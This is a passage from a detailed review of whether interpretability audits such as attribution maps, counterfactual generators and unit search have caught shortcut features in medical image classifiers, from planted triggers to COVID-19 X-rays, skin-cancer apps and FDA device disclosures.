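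Cardozo and colleagues' classifier learned from 70 models with exactly the same artifact, though it was never given a description of what to look for. To copy the method, a hospital would have to train dozens of models with the shortcut and dozens without it, so it would already need to know which shortcut it was looking for. The result shows that the explanations contain evidence of the shortcut, but not that anyone could use that evidence to detect an unknown one.

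The choice of images also matters. Sun and colleagues used only images in which adding the artifact reversed the prediction, the easiest cases for an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues' comparison on untagged images is the opposite extreme. Test images from the same source as the training data usually contain the shortcut, and in the two-hospital example every X-ray has a marker. A typical auditor would therefore have many images that show the feature, mixed with others in which it makes little difference to the prediction.

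The attribution methods differed too. Adebayo and colleagues used only gradient-based methods, which Sun and colleagues also found less dependable. SHAP maps might have helped the uninformed participants more than SmoothGrad did, but neither study tested this.

### Pooling many maps

A person who looks at a few dozen maps can miss a pattern that would show up across thousands. OSCAR addresses this by ranking image regions by attribution across a whole test set. Achara and colleagues tested it on correlations they had created by selecting the training images. In one experiment, they chose 10,000 chest X-rays so that, with only 50 exceptions, all the women had fluid around the lung and none of the men did.

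The audited model and OSCAR's comparison model for sex could agree simply because both look at the chest, so the method removes whatever the balanced comparison model can explain. What remains is the partial correlation:

r = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))

Here 1 is the audited model, 2 the sex model and 3 the balanced model. If r₁₂ is 0.7, r₁₃ is 0.5 and r₂₃ is 0.4, the result is 0.5/0.79, or 0.63. If r₁₂ were only 0.2, the balanced model would explain all the agreement between the audited model and the sex model, and the result would be 0.

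On the chest X-rays, the partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, and it fell towards zero as the researchers raised the share of exceptions to 40%. A probe for sex did not reveal the bias. On one network, its AUC was 0.924 for the most biased model and 0.909 for the balanced one, another case of a network containing information that it does not necessarily use.

OSCAR needs a recorded attribute, images that line up with one another, and enough data to train the balanced model. An auditor who has the attribute on record could instead split the test set by sex and diagnosis. Achara and colleagues did this first, and the most biased network was right for only about 26% of the patients in its worst group. OSCAR also locates the shortcut. This helped with photographs of faces, where weakening the suspect regions inside a network raised accuracy in the worst group from 21% to 75%. On chest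 X-rays, the same change raised worst-group accuracy only from 26% to 30%.

An average over the whole test set can hide a shortcut that appears in different places in different images. Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, therefore kept a separate map for each image and sorted the maps into eight recurring patterns, or shortcut groups. In chest X-rays, the patterns linked to sex concentrated around the shadow of the breast and in lower areas outside the lungs. The groups also helped the researchers locate errors. They measured each group's error rate on half the test images and used those rates to rank the other half by risk. The riskiest fifth of the ranked images contained far more than a fifth of the errors.

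They also used the maps to modify the models. One chest X-ray model had a gap of 37 percentage points between its best and worst groups of patients. Weakening the shortcut regions inside the model while strengthening the medically relevant ones cut the gap by 13 points, and further rounds of weakening brought the total reduction to 20 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Weakening the shortcut regions alone did not work reliably for tissue slides from different medical centres or skin images from different collections. Differences in staining, colour and resolution affect the whole image, so there may be no separate region to weaken.

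This method also starts from a single recorded attribute. The researchers suggest that auditors use other software to propose candidate attributes and then test them one at a time.

### Generating images to reveal hidden triggers

Auditors can also search for features that none of their images contain. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 triggers in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong answer. Four were patches, such as a smiley face that made the network label any photograph "bullfrog". Four were visual styles, such as the texture of elephant skin, and four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada". For each trigger, the researchers altered only about one in every 1,500 to 3,000 eligible training images, so a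 test on ordinary photographs would reveal very little.

Researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images containing a patch planted as a trigger. Most struggled to locate the patch better than a simple edge detector did. The researchers then tried nine methods that generate or assemble images to push the network towards the wrong answer, hoping these images would resemble the trigger. They showed the images to 1,000 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options. With even the best single method, people chose correctly less than half the time, compared with the 12.5% expected from guessing. No method worked when the trigger was an image style. Images produced for the internal units most closely linked to the wrong answer helped less than images produced for the answer itself.

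Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that a follow-up competition set a new record on the multiple-choice task. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon. These results are more impressive because the triggers were fairly weak, changing the network's answer in only 18% to 40% of cases.

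Of these experiments, the competition comes closest to an open-ended search, but the entrants knew that the network contained four triggers, that each was an everyday object, and which wrong answer each one produced. Both entries that named all four also used a clean network for comparison, whereas a hospital that buys a diagnostic product has no clean copy of it. One of the two entries, *TextCAVs* (2024), turns words into directions inside a network, so the auditor can test a concept without collecting pictures of it. It then lists the words to which the altered network is much more sensitive than the clean one.

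### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

Planted shortcuts are often stronger than natural ones. Casper and colleagues warn that planting tends to link the trigger strongly to the answer, so planted triggers may be much easier to find than real faults. Researchers can reduce this problem by varying the shortcut's strength, as Sun and colleagues did with their artifacts and Rane and colleagues did with their artificial microscope lens. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) does this with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. Its planted cue accompanies the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, and a clean version has no cue linked to the class.

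Planted shortcuts also differ from natural ones in ways other than strength. A pasted tag has sharp edges, a known position and no connection with the disease. A chest drain lies close to the collapsed lung it treats, so a map that highlights the area could be showing the drain or the lung. Most of these experiments also planted only one shortcut per model. A natural dataset may contain dozens, and a network can switch to another when a developer removes the first, as Hill and colleagues' knee X-ray networks did.

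A method that misses a strong, isolated artifact will probably miss a fainter one of the same kind, so failures on planted shortcuts should count for more than successes. But a method that fails on a planted shortcut may still help someone find a real one. A radiologist knows that drains accompany collapsed lungs and may recognise the problem from a rather poor map, whereas no medical knowledge would lead anyone to suspect that a fork in an image makes a model predict a cicada. Casper and colleagues likewise caution that failing their benchmark may not be strong evidence against a tool.

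Some methods have at least found plausible shortcuts that nobody had planted. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tested its method on synthetic data and then applied it to a model classifying CheXpert X-rays as normal or abnormal. One of the model's top concepts, which the method labelled "wiring", responded to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. Researchers had already known for years that medical devices could act as shortcuts in chest X-rays.

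## What have audits found in research models of medical images?

Research models have no list of planted shortcuts to score an audit against, so the order of events is the best guide to what the audit contributed.

### COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many research groups published models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that developers had often taken the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. In those datasets, any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the left and right markers, predicted the label perfectly.

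The groups had mostly released instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. DeGrave and his co-authors therefore built a representative model, varied its design and audited hundreds of versions. They assembled their first dataset in the usual way, combining a repository of 408 COVID-19 X-rays, gathered from publications and websites, with negative images from the NIH collection. Their second dataset came from the Valencia region of Spain, with positive images from several hospitals and negative images from only one.

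Models trained on the first dataset did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Models trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the first dataset, so drawing all the images from one region had not solved the problem.

The researchers then tested other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better. X-rays in publications might show more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, which were labeled from laboratory tests and could include positive patients with clear lungs. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

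Next they made attribution maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that compares each image with many reference images instead of a single blank one. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted side markers, image edges, and arrows and notes that appeared only in the images from publications.

The team also trained a pair of generators to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. The generators changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders. They had learned these differences from the two sets of images, without using the classifiers. The classifiers' predictions reliably flipped on the altered images, so the changes must have included features that the classifiers used, but the test didn't show which ones.

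Editing one feature at a time gave clearer evidence. When the researchers swapped the side markers between a positive X-ray and a negative one, the negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The positive image's log odds fell by 5.63, which divides the odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's log odds by more than the marker did, and only four raised the negative image's log odds by more. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. The log odds rose by 6.57, and again only four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect. These results come from individual examples.

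The audit was open-ended and the interventions confirmed its findings, although Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study had already given good reason to suspect text markers. The external test had exposed the failure before the audit, so the audit did not discover it. Physics World and the researchers' own department, the University of Washington's Allen School, describe the same order of events. Suspicion first arose even earlier, from looking at how developers had assembled the data, without a test or an explanation of the model.

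It is less clear whether the findings came before deployment. The Allen School reports that several hospitals had deployed at least one of the published models, COVID-Net, possibly only for research. DeGrave thought that clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### Could a model pass the external test and still rely on a shortcut?

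DeGrave and colleagues argue that external testing alone is insufficient because a shortcut may also work at the new hospital. They trained networks to recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and the networks could also do this on external images. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a classifier could use signs of sex in both. The difference in patients' positions also appeared in both datasets. They concluded that shortcuts probably also produced some of the remaining external performance, and that real signs of disease accounted for only a minority of the original performance.

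The argument is sound, as chest drains show. But the COVID-19 models failed their external test badly, so they are not an example of an audit exposing a model that had passed. The finding about shoulder position comes closest, because the maps led the researchers to a cue that worked in both datasets, which an external score could not have singled out. This is a good reason to audit a model as well as test it, but weaker support for the researchers' conclusion that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. A tester who thought of positioning could also have checked for it by comparing patients imaged in similar positions.

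*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) audited data sets, rather than a diagnostic model, for shortcuts that affect the whole image, which saliency maps tend to miss. Its "detectives" are networks that have passed checks showing that they respond to one chosen property, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the positive images from the negative ones, a diagnostic model could use that property as a shortcut. This test revealed both sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, an early open collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but neither in three collections assembled by medical professionals. Developers could run the test before training a diagnostic model, but they would have to choose which properties to check.

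### Recognising a patient's race

Radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from an X-ray. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, using three large collections of chest X-rays. When they tested each network on the other two collections, the AUC for identifying Black patients was between 0.96 and 0.98. A diagnostic model could therefore, in principle, use race as a shortcut.

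The researchers then tried to find out how the networks did it. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, which should include most of the bone, left the AUC at 0.94 or above.

Attribution maps didn't help much either. When the researchers covered the regions the maps highlighted, the AUC fell but remained at least 0.67. In most cases, a network given only one ninth of the image did almost as well as one given all of it. Networks still worked on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were X-rays. The evidence was almost everywhere in the image, and the researchers, who called these experiments "non-contributory", could not isolate any feature responsible.

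Later work has pointed to the way technicians take and process the images. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) investigated whether the number of pixels of each shade of grey is enough to identify race, without information about how the pixels are arranged. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026), which reviews the research, reports that it is. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical settings also contribute, including the view from which the X-ray is taken, and that correcting for them reduced the tendency to miss disease in underserved patients. Gichoya and colleagues had found that models could still recognize race when all the images came from one hospital or one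 type of equipment. That doesn't rule out Lotter's explanation, because technicians can position patients differently at the same machine.

An automated audit reached a similar conclusion. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, built a system that describes in words how two large sets of X-rays differ. A language model examines 20 images from each set and proposes differences. A second model then scores how well each proposed description c fits every image x in the full sets A and B:

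score(c) = (average fit of c to images in A) − (average fit of c to images in B)

The system returns the best proposals to the language model for another round. On 57 pairs of image sets with known differences, its first choice scored 47% for accuracy, compared with 2% for the general-purpose system it was based on. When Shen and colleagues applied it to race prediction, it found differences in how the images had been taken, not in the patients' anatomy. Such descriptions are useful hypotheses, but a network may not rely on the differences they describe.

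The pattern may not hold for other kinds of scan. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022), networks predicted age and sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but predicted race less accurately. Their race predictions also did not generalize well to another institution, and seemed to depend on other characteristics that differed between racial groups.

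None of this establishes that diagnostic models use race. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, and trained a small classifier to predict race from its internal activations. The classifier's AUC was only 0.639 on images from the same source, far below that of networks trained specifically to recognise race. They also tried three ways of preparing the images. The table shows the results on an external collection.

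| Preparation of the images | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Average difference in disease AUC between racial groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Hide everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Adjust local contrast | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

Hiding everything outside the lungs removed the most racial information but didn't change the difference between groups, while adjusting the contrast reduced that difference slightly without removing any racial information. The changes are small, and four rows of results are too few to be conclusive, but they give little reason to treat the amount of racial information as a measure of unfairness. Cropping looks like the best compromise because it reduced both the racial information and the difference between groups with almost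 no loss of accuracy.

Researchers trained and tested networks and found that they could recognise race, but interpretability methods did not explain how. This does not meet the definition of a catch, because nobody identified a specific feature or confirmed that a diagnostic model was using it.

### Eyeliner and low haemoglobin

In a few studies, the audit gave the first sign of a problem. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, mainly at Google, audited classifiers for eight tasks that used photographs of the eye, photographs of the retina and chest X-rays. They used StylEx, a counterfactual method that changes one attribute of an image at a time.

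1. The researchers train a classifier and continue only if it performs well, with an AUC of roughly 0.8 or more.
2. They train an image generator to reproduce the original images while preserving the classifier's predictions, so that it learns to represent details that matter to the classifier.
3. The generator has many internal settings, each of which controls some aspect of the picture. Software turns each setting up and down and records how often the classifier's score changes by more than 0.15.
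4. For the most influential settings, a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists looks at pairs of images and tries to say what has changed and why it might matter.

Many of the results were reassuring. The cataract classifier responded to the spoke-shaped clouding that doctors look for, and the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged heart. But a classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the outer eye gave higher scores when the generator made the eyeliner thicker and denser. The same change raised the predicted probability that the patient was female, and low haemoglobin is common among women of reproductive age. The panel suspected the classifier was using make-up as a sign of sex and age, and said developers would need to deal with this before considering the model for use.

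This seems to have been a real discovery. The panel had no list of suspected features that included eyeliner, and a reader could easily have taken an attribution map that highlighted the eyelid as evidence that the classifier used the pale tissue doctors check for anaemia. No failed test prompted the finding, and the classifier was a research model.

The study did not confirm that eyeliner itself changes the classifier's score. The score changed when the generator altered the image, which is a kind of intervention, but "eyeliner" is the panel's description of the change, and the generator may also have altered the eyelashes or the shading of the lid. Lang and colleagues present their interpretations as hypotheses and say that the results do not establish causes. A follow-up study could photograph the same people with and without eyeliner and compare the scores. It could also measure how much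 accuracy the classifier loses among women who don't wear make-up.

Other findings show why confirmation matters. The brightness of a chest X-ray affected the abnormality score, perhaps because the portable machines used for sicker patients produce images of different brightness. But the paper's results section links abnormality with darker, over-exposed images, while its abstract links it with under-exposure. In the race classifier, a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that a patient was Black. The panel had expected the opposite, because bedside X-rays tend to show the collarbone higher and Black patients are in hospital more often. They then noticed that White patients were overrepresented among the bedside images in the training data. That explanation is plausible and fits the later evidence about acquisition settings, but the panel reached it only after seeing the result.

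Sometimes the experts could see a change but not describe it. The generator also works best on standardised images. The researchers warn that it can perform poorly on ordinary photographs of skin, where backgrounds and lighting vary.

### Searching a melanoma classifier for known artifacts

SemanticLens takes a different approach, by making the units inside a network searchable with text. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, used it to audit a melanoma classifier trained on a public collection of skin images. For each unit, the software collects the image patches that excite it most and passes them through a second model that places pictures and text in the same mathematical space. The average position of the patches, v, represents the unit. The software then compares it with a text description t:

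match = cos(t, v) − cos(t₀, v)

Here cos is the cosine similarity and t₀ is the position of an empty description, which serves as a baseline. A unit whose patches mostly show rulers should match "ruler" well. A separate attribution method estimates how much each unit contributes to the classifier's predictions.

The researchers listed signs that dermatologists use to identify melanoma, such as a ragged border, and artifacts that earlier studies had reported, including hairs, plasters, red skin, rulers and pen marks. They found units for several of the real signs, but also for red skin, blue plasters and measurement scales. Red skin and plasters contributed strongly to predictions that a mole was not melanoma. Scales contributed slightly more to predictions of melanoma.

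They then pasted plasters and rulers from real photographs into clean test images, and gave other images a reddish tint. This confirmed that the classifier was sensitive to these artifacts, but finding the relevant units was not enough to fix the problem. When the researchers switched off 40 of the 512 units in the layer just before the output, accuracy on clean images improved slightly, but a red tint still lowered accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, evidently because the remaining units still carried information about the artifacts. Only retraining on images with added artifacts made the classifier much less sensitive to them.

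This audit meets three of the conditions for a catch. The auditors found the artifacts in a research model, did so before any reported test failure, and confirmed the result with an intervention. But they already knew what to look for, because earlier studies had established that rulers and plasters could mislead skin classifiers. A tester with the same list could have checked for the problem by pasting these objects into images, without examining any units.

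SemanticLens also flags important units that match nothing on the list, so it can reveal features that nobody thought to include. Dreyer and colleagues examined such units in a general photograph classifier and found that it associated oxen with palm trees, watermarks and Indian people. They reported no comparable surprise in the melanoma classifier. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde et al., 2025) gives further evidence that interpretability methods can help developers find artifacts and reduce their effects. The study used four medical datasets, containing both planted and natural artifacts, and its models included convolutional networks and vision transformers.

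### Shortcuts inherited from foundation models

Many developers now build diagnostic classifiers on top of a foundation model instead of training a whole network. A shortcut in the foundation model can affect every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, studied this with PubMedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and their captions. They used it to build a COVID-19 classifier from the same two public sources that the 2020 audit examined, NIH and the web repository.

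The classifier had an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over positive and negative cases. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly, but among the web repository's images it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 patients without COVID-19 (40%). The overall false positive rate was only 14% because the other 45 negative images came from the NIH.

To find the cause, the researchers examined PubMedCLIP itself. The model turns each image into a list of numbers, and the similarity of two images is

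y = Φ(x) · Φ(x′)

where Φ(x) and Φ(x′) are the two lists. Their method, BiLRP, divides y among pairs of regions, one from each image, to show which parts make the model treat the images as similar. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came from written annotations that appeared in both. The analysis needed no record of where the images came from and no diagnostic classifier, so in principle a developer could run it before building anything on the foundation model.

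A simple breakdown of the results by source exposed the problem, and Kauffmann and colleagues report it before they turn to the explanation. Their institute, BIFOLD, says that common benchmarks do not detect this kind of flaw, which is true of overall accuracy. The 2020 audit had also shown that text was a shortcut in this combination of datasets. The explanation was still useful because it traced the problem to the foundation model.

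The researchers' most direct intervention was on CLIP, the general image-and-text model from which PubMedCLIP was adapted. Adding a logo to every picture of a truck lowered the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier from 85.0% to 80.5%. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text restored accuracy on the pictures with logos to 85.0%. This makes it more likely that PubMedCLIP also relied on text, but the equivalent test for PubMedCLIP would be to remove the annotations from the X-rays.

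Most other audits of medical foundation models have started with a feature the auditors already suspected. RSNA's *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023) compares a foundation model with the researchers' own reference model, using 127,118 chest X-rays. In the foundation model, features related to disease detection differed significantly between men and women and between Asian and Black patients, and its performance varied across groups. The researchers had chosen sex and race in advance. Similarly, Pedersen and colleagues set out to look for chest drains in their 2026 study of MedCLIP. The RoentMod tests of ElixrB and Ark+ used edited images and did not examine the models' internals.

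### The cases compared

None of these cases meets all four conditions for a catch. The eyeliner finding comes closest, but it still needs confirmation, which a fairly simple experiment could provide.

| Case | First sign of trouble | What interpretability added | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays (DeGrave and colleagues) | Positive and negative images came from different sources, and performance then fell on external images | Pointed to text markers and shoulder position | Yes: edits to both features changed the predictions |
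| Race from X-rays (Gichoya and colleagues) | Networks trained to predict race succeeded | Very little, as no region stood out | No single cause isolated; later work points to acquisition settings |
| Low haemoglobin from eye photographs (Lang and colleagues) | The audit itself | Suggested eyeliner as a shortcut | Partial: only in generated images |
| Melanoma classifier (Dreyer and colleagues) | Earlier studies had reported the same artifacts | Located units for red skin, plasters and rulers | Yes: adding artifacts to clean images affected the predictions |
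| PubMedCLIP (Kauffmann and colleagues) | The 2020 audit of the same sources, and a 40% false positive rate in one of them | Traced the problem to text in the foundation model | Indirect: a logo test on the related CLIP model |

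## Has an audit caught a shortcut in a medical product already on sale?

The main public evidence comes from the dermatology study *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), in which DeGrave and colleagues used counterfactual images to examine five skin-cancer classifiers. Two of the five were phone apps that anyone could download. The researchers found that the apps responded to features with no clear medical meaning, but only after the apps had been released to the public. The team posted its results in May 2023 and published the final paper that December.

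### The five classifiers

Some of the classifiers were built for ordinary photographs and others for dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| Classifier | What it was | Images it was built for | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier, trained on the original data | Both kinds | Research |
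| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic classifier | Ordinary photographs | A later version was approved in Europe |
| Scanoma | Commercial phone app | Ordinary photographs | Available to the public |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Phone app | Ordinary photographs | Available to the public |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic images | Research |

The researchers could audit the apps because each download included the classifier itself. They unpacked the Android files, rebuilt both networks in their own software and compared them with the originals on 1,000 images. The rebuilt Scanoma network gave almost identical scores (a correlation of 0.99), and the other app's network matched exactly when given the same input.

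ModelDerm's developers declined to share the latest version because of their commercial plans, so the audit covers a predecessor of the approved product. The approved product may or may not have the same faults. Neither app was approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). According to Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), the agency had not approved any computer vision model for dermatology at that time.

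### What the dermatologists noticed

For all five classifiers, the difference the two dermatologists noted most often in their blinded comparisons was how dark the mole was. Darker pigment usually raised the malignancy score, just as it would raise a dermatologist's suspicion. The exception was ModelDerm, where darker pigment lowered the score on dermoscopic images, a type of image it had never been trained on. Several classifiers also responded to other recognised signs of melanoma, such as an irregular pigment network or more colours.

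The skin around the mole also affected the models' predictions. Visible grooves in the skin made Scanoma and ModelDerm more likely to classify a mole as benign, and Scanoma wrongly flagged one harmless mole partly because the surrounding skin had few grooves. Hair usually lowered the malignancy score in dermoscopic images but could raise it in ordinary photographs. A pink tint across the image lowered DeepDerm's malignancy score and raised Scanoma's. In ordinary photographs, darker surrounding skin raised the malignancy score, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin.

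Not all of these features are clearly spurious. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, which also affected the scores, can reflect sun exposure, a real risk factor for melanoma. Hair and skin grooves give clues to where on the body a mole is. DeGrave and colleagues were firmest about lighting and colour balance, calling them "almost certainly undesirable" influences. DeGrave says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that either one could cause pinkness.

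It is harder to show where the classifiers learned to rely on these features. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior author, suggested to Stanford HAI that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain the results for ordinary photographs, but in dermoscopic images hair mostly had the opposite effect. Neither app's developer had published its training data, so outsiders cannot check whether hair, skin grooves or a pink tint predicted the label in that data. The audit showed only that the apps responded to doubtful features, though it is reasonable to infer that these are learned shortcuts.

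The choice of method seems to have mattered. Early in the project, the team made attribution maps with Expected Gradients, SHAP and Grad-CAM, and learned only that a classifier might be focusing on the mole. To check whether its generator would invent features, the team also added a red dot to every melanoma image used to train two generators, but not to the images used to train the classifier. The older technique still altered the dot, but the team's revised version did not.

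### Changing the colour of 20,260 images

To confirm the finding about the pink tint, the researchers shifted the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images and recorded how each classifier's score changed. They tried a range of tints, all visible but still plausible in a photograph. The scores moved in the directions the counterfactual images had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 for DeepDerm, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the threshold for malignancy were 0.5, a fall of that size would change the result for an image scored 0.6 from malignant to benign.

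This is good evidence that the classifiers use colour, because nothing else in the images changed. It is weaker evidence about what happens to people who use the apps, because the experiment measured changes in the score rather than additional wrong diagnoses, and it used dermoscopic images, while both apps were built for ordinary photographs. In the ordinary photographs, hair and darker surrounding skin were among the ten most frequently noted differences, but pinkness was not. The evidence about hair and skin texture comes only from generated images.

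### Did testing already show the problem?

DeGrave and colleagues also tested the five classifiers on 282 images from Stanford's clinics, all with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy. The images became public only after the team had obtained the classifiers, so the classifiers could not have trained on them. None performed satisfactorily. An earlier study using the same collection had reported that dermatology classifiers did worse on darker skin.

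The audit meets the first condition for a catch because the dermatologists could report anything they noticed, and it meets the second for colour. It fails the third because testing had already found problems. It also fails the fourth for the two apps, which had already been released.

Even so, the audit identified specific causes to investigate, which nobody had named in advance and which could not be inferred from the test scores. With only the scores, a developer could have blamed the poor results on the Stanford images, which included uncommon conditions and probably many difficult cases, since doctors tend to biopsy the moles they are unsure about. The audit also suggested two ways the known weakness on dark skin could arise. The classifiers might respond to skin tone directly, or to lighting and colour errors, which are more common in pictures of dark skin because manufacturers often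 adjust cameras to suit light skin.

A reassuring audit does not prove that a classifier is accurate. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists more often than any other classifier about which of two pictures looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at identifying melanomas. A classifier can respond to the changes that experts consider important and still give them the wrong weight.

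### Surgical ink and scale bars

Researchers found a serious fault in a marketed skin classifier by testing it for a feature they suspected, the violet ink surgeons often use to mark a suspicious mole before removing it. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), Winkler and colleagues photographed 130 moles and melanomas with and without ink and gave both sets of pictures to a classifier approved in Europe. They then cropped the marked pictures to remove the ink. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they reported.

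| Images | Harmless moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Melanomas found (of 23) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 17 | 22 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 58 | 23 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 3 | 23 | 0.993 |

False alarms more than tripled on the same moles. The AUC fell only slightly because every lesion in the second set had ink. If ink raises all the scores by a similar amount, the ranking of the lesions barely changes, but many more harmless moles cross the fixed threshold for a warning. A developer who looked only at the AUC could have missed most of the problem.

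The cropped pictures produced fewer false alarms than the original unmarked ones. Something else around the moles may also have been raising the scores, or the classifier may work better when the mole fills the frame. Comparing the first two rows therefore gives the clearest evidence of the ink's effect.

The researchers also made attribution maps from plain gradients, and these linked the ink to the false alarms. The maps helped explain the result, but the researchers had already designed the experiment to test ink. They suggested that ink had been more common in the melanoma images used for training, which would make it a shortcut in the strict sense.

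A second experiment on FotoFinder's Moleanalyzer-pro tested the effect of the scale bars that imaging equipment adds to pictures. Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021), in *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, digitally added bars from six sources to images of 130 lesions. Without a bar, the classifier correctly identified 87.9% of the harmless moles as benign. Four of the six bars reduced that figure to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one bar the classifier flagged every harmless mole. The bars did not significantly change the share of melanomas it found. One bar reduced the AUC to 0.520, close to chance.

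These experiments measured the harm much more directly than the counterfactual audit did. They were also simpler, needing only altered copies of a modest set of images and access to the classifier's outputs. A manufacturer could easily have run either one before release if someone had thought to test for ink or scale bars.

An open-ended audit might not have suggested testing ink or scale bars, since counterfactual images can miss rare features. Neither was among the ten differences that dermatologists working with DeGrave and colleagues noted most often on either kind of image. However, Moleanalyzer-pro was not one of the five classifiers they examined, so this does not show that the method would have missed its faults. Developers could combine the approaches by using an audit to suggest features and then photographing the same moles with and without each one.

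### What the public can learn about pre-market tests

The FDA publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised, with a summary document for many of them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this material for all 903 devices listed by the end of August 2024, about three quarters of them for radiology.

| Published information | Devices |
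|---|---|
| A clinical performance study took place | 505 of 903 (55.9%) |
| No such study took place | 218 of 903 (24.1%) |
| Not stated | 180 of 903 (19.9%) |
| Results or data by sex | 145 of the 505 with a study (28.7%) |
| Results or data by age | 117 of the 505 with a study (23.2%) |
| AUC | 82 of the 505 with a study (16.2%) |

Only 13% of the 903 devices had public information broken down by age. Even fewer summaries probably cover chest drains or scanner types, which manufacturers have less reason to report than age or sex. For about half of the devices with a clinical study, the documents did not show whether researchers had used existing records or followed new patients.

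Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, usually within a few years of authorisation. A clinical study was on record for 30% of the recalled devices and 57% of the others. Many of the recalls may have had nothing to do with the model, since two thirds of the recalled devices combined software with hardware, compared with about a quarter of the rest. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that untested image models are more likely to fail.

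Public evidence of prospective testing was still scarce at the end of 2025. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports on an August 2026 study of 1,357 devices. The researchers could link only 34 of them to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients from the start of the study, and only three of the 1,059 radiology devices. One reason is that most devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route accounted for 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*.

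A missing entry in a public summary doesn't prove that a manufacturer skipped a test. Diab and Lotter, researchers at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute who have helped develop FDA-cleared devices, distinguish how rigorously a device was tested from how much of that testing is public. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that, in their experience, the agency expects test data from several hospitals whose data was not used in training. They suspect that nearly all AI devices that take measurements from images were tested on clinical data, even where the summary does not mention it.

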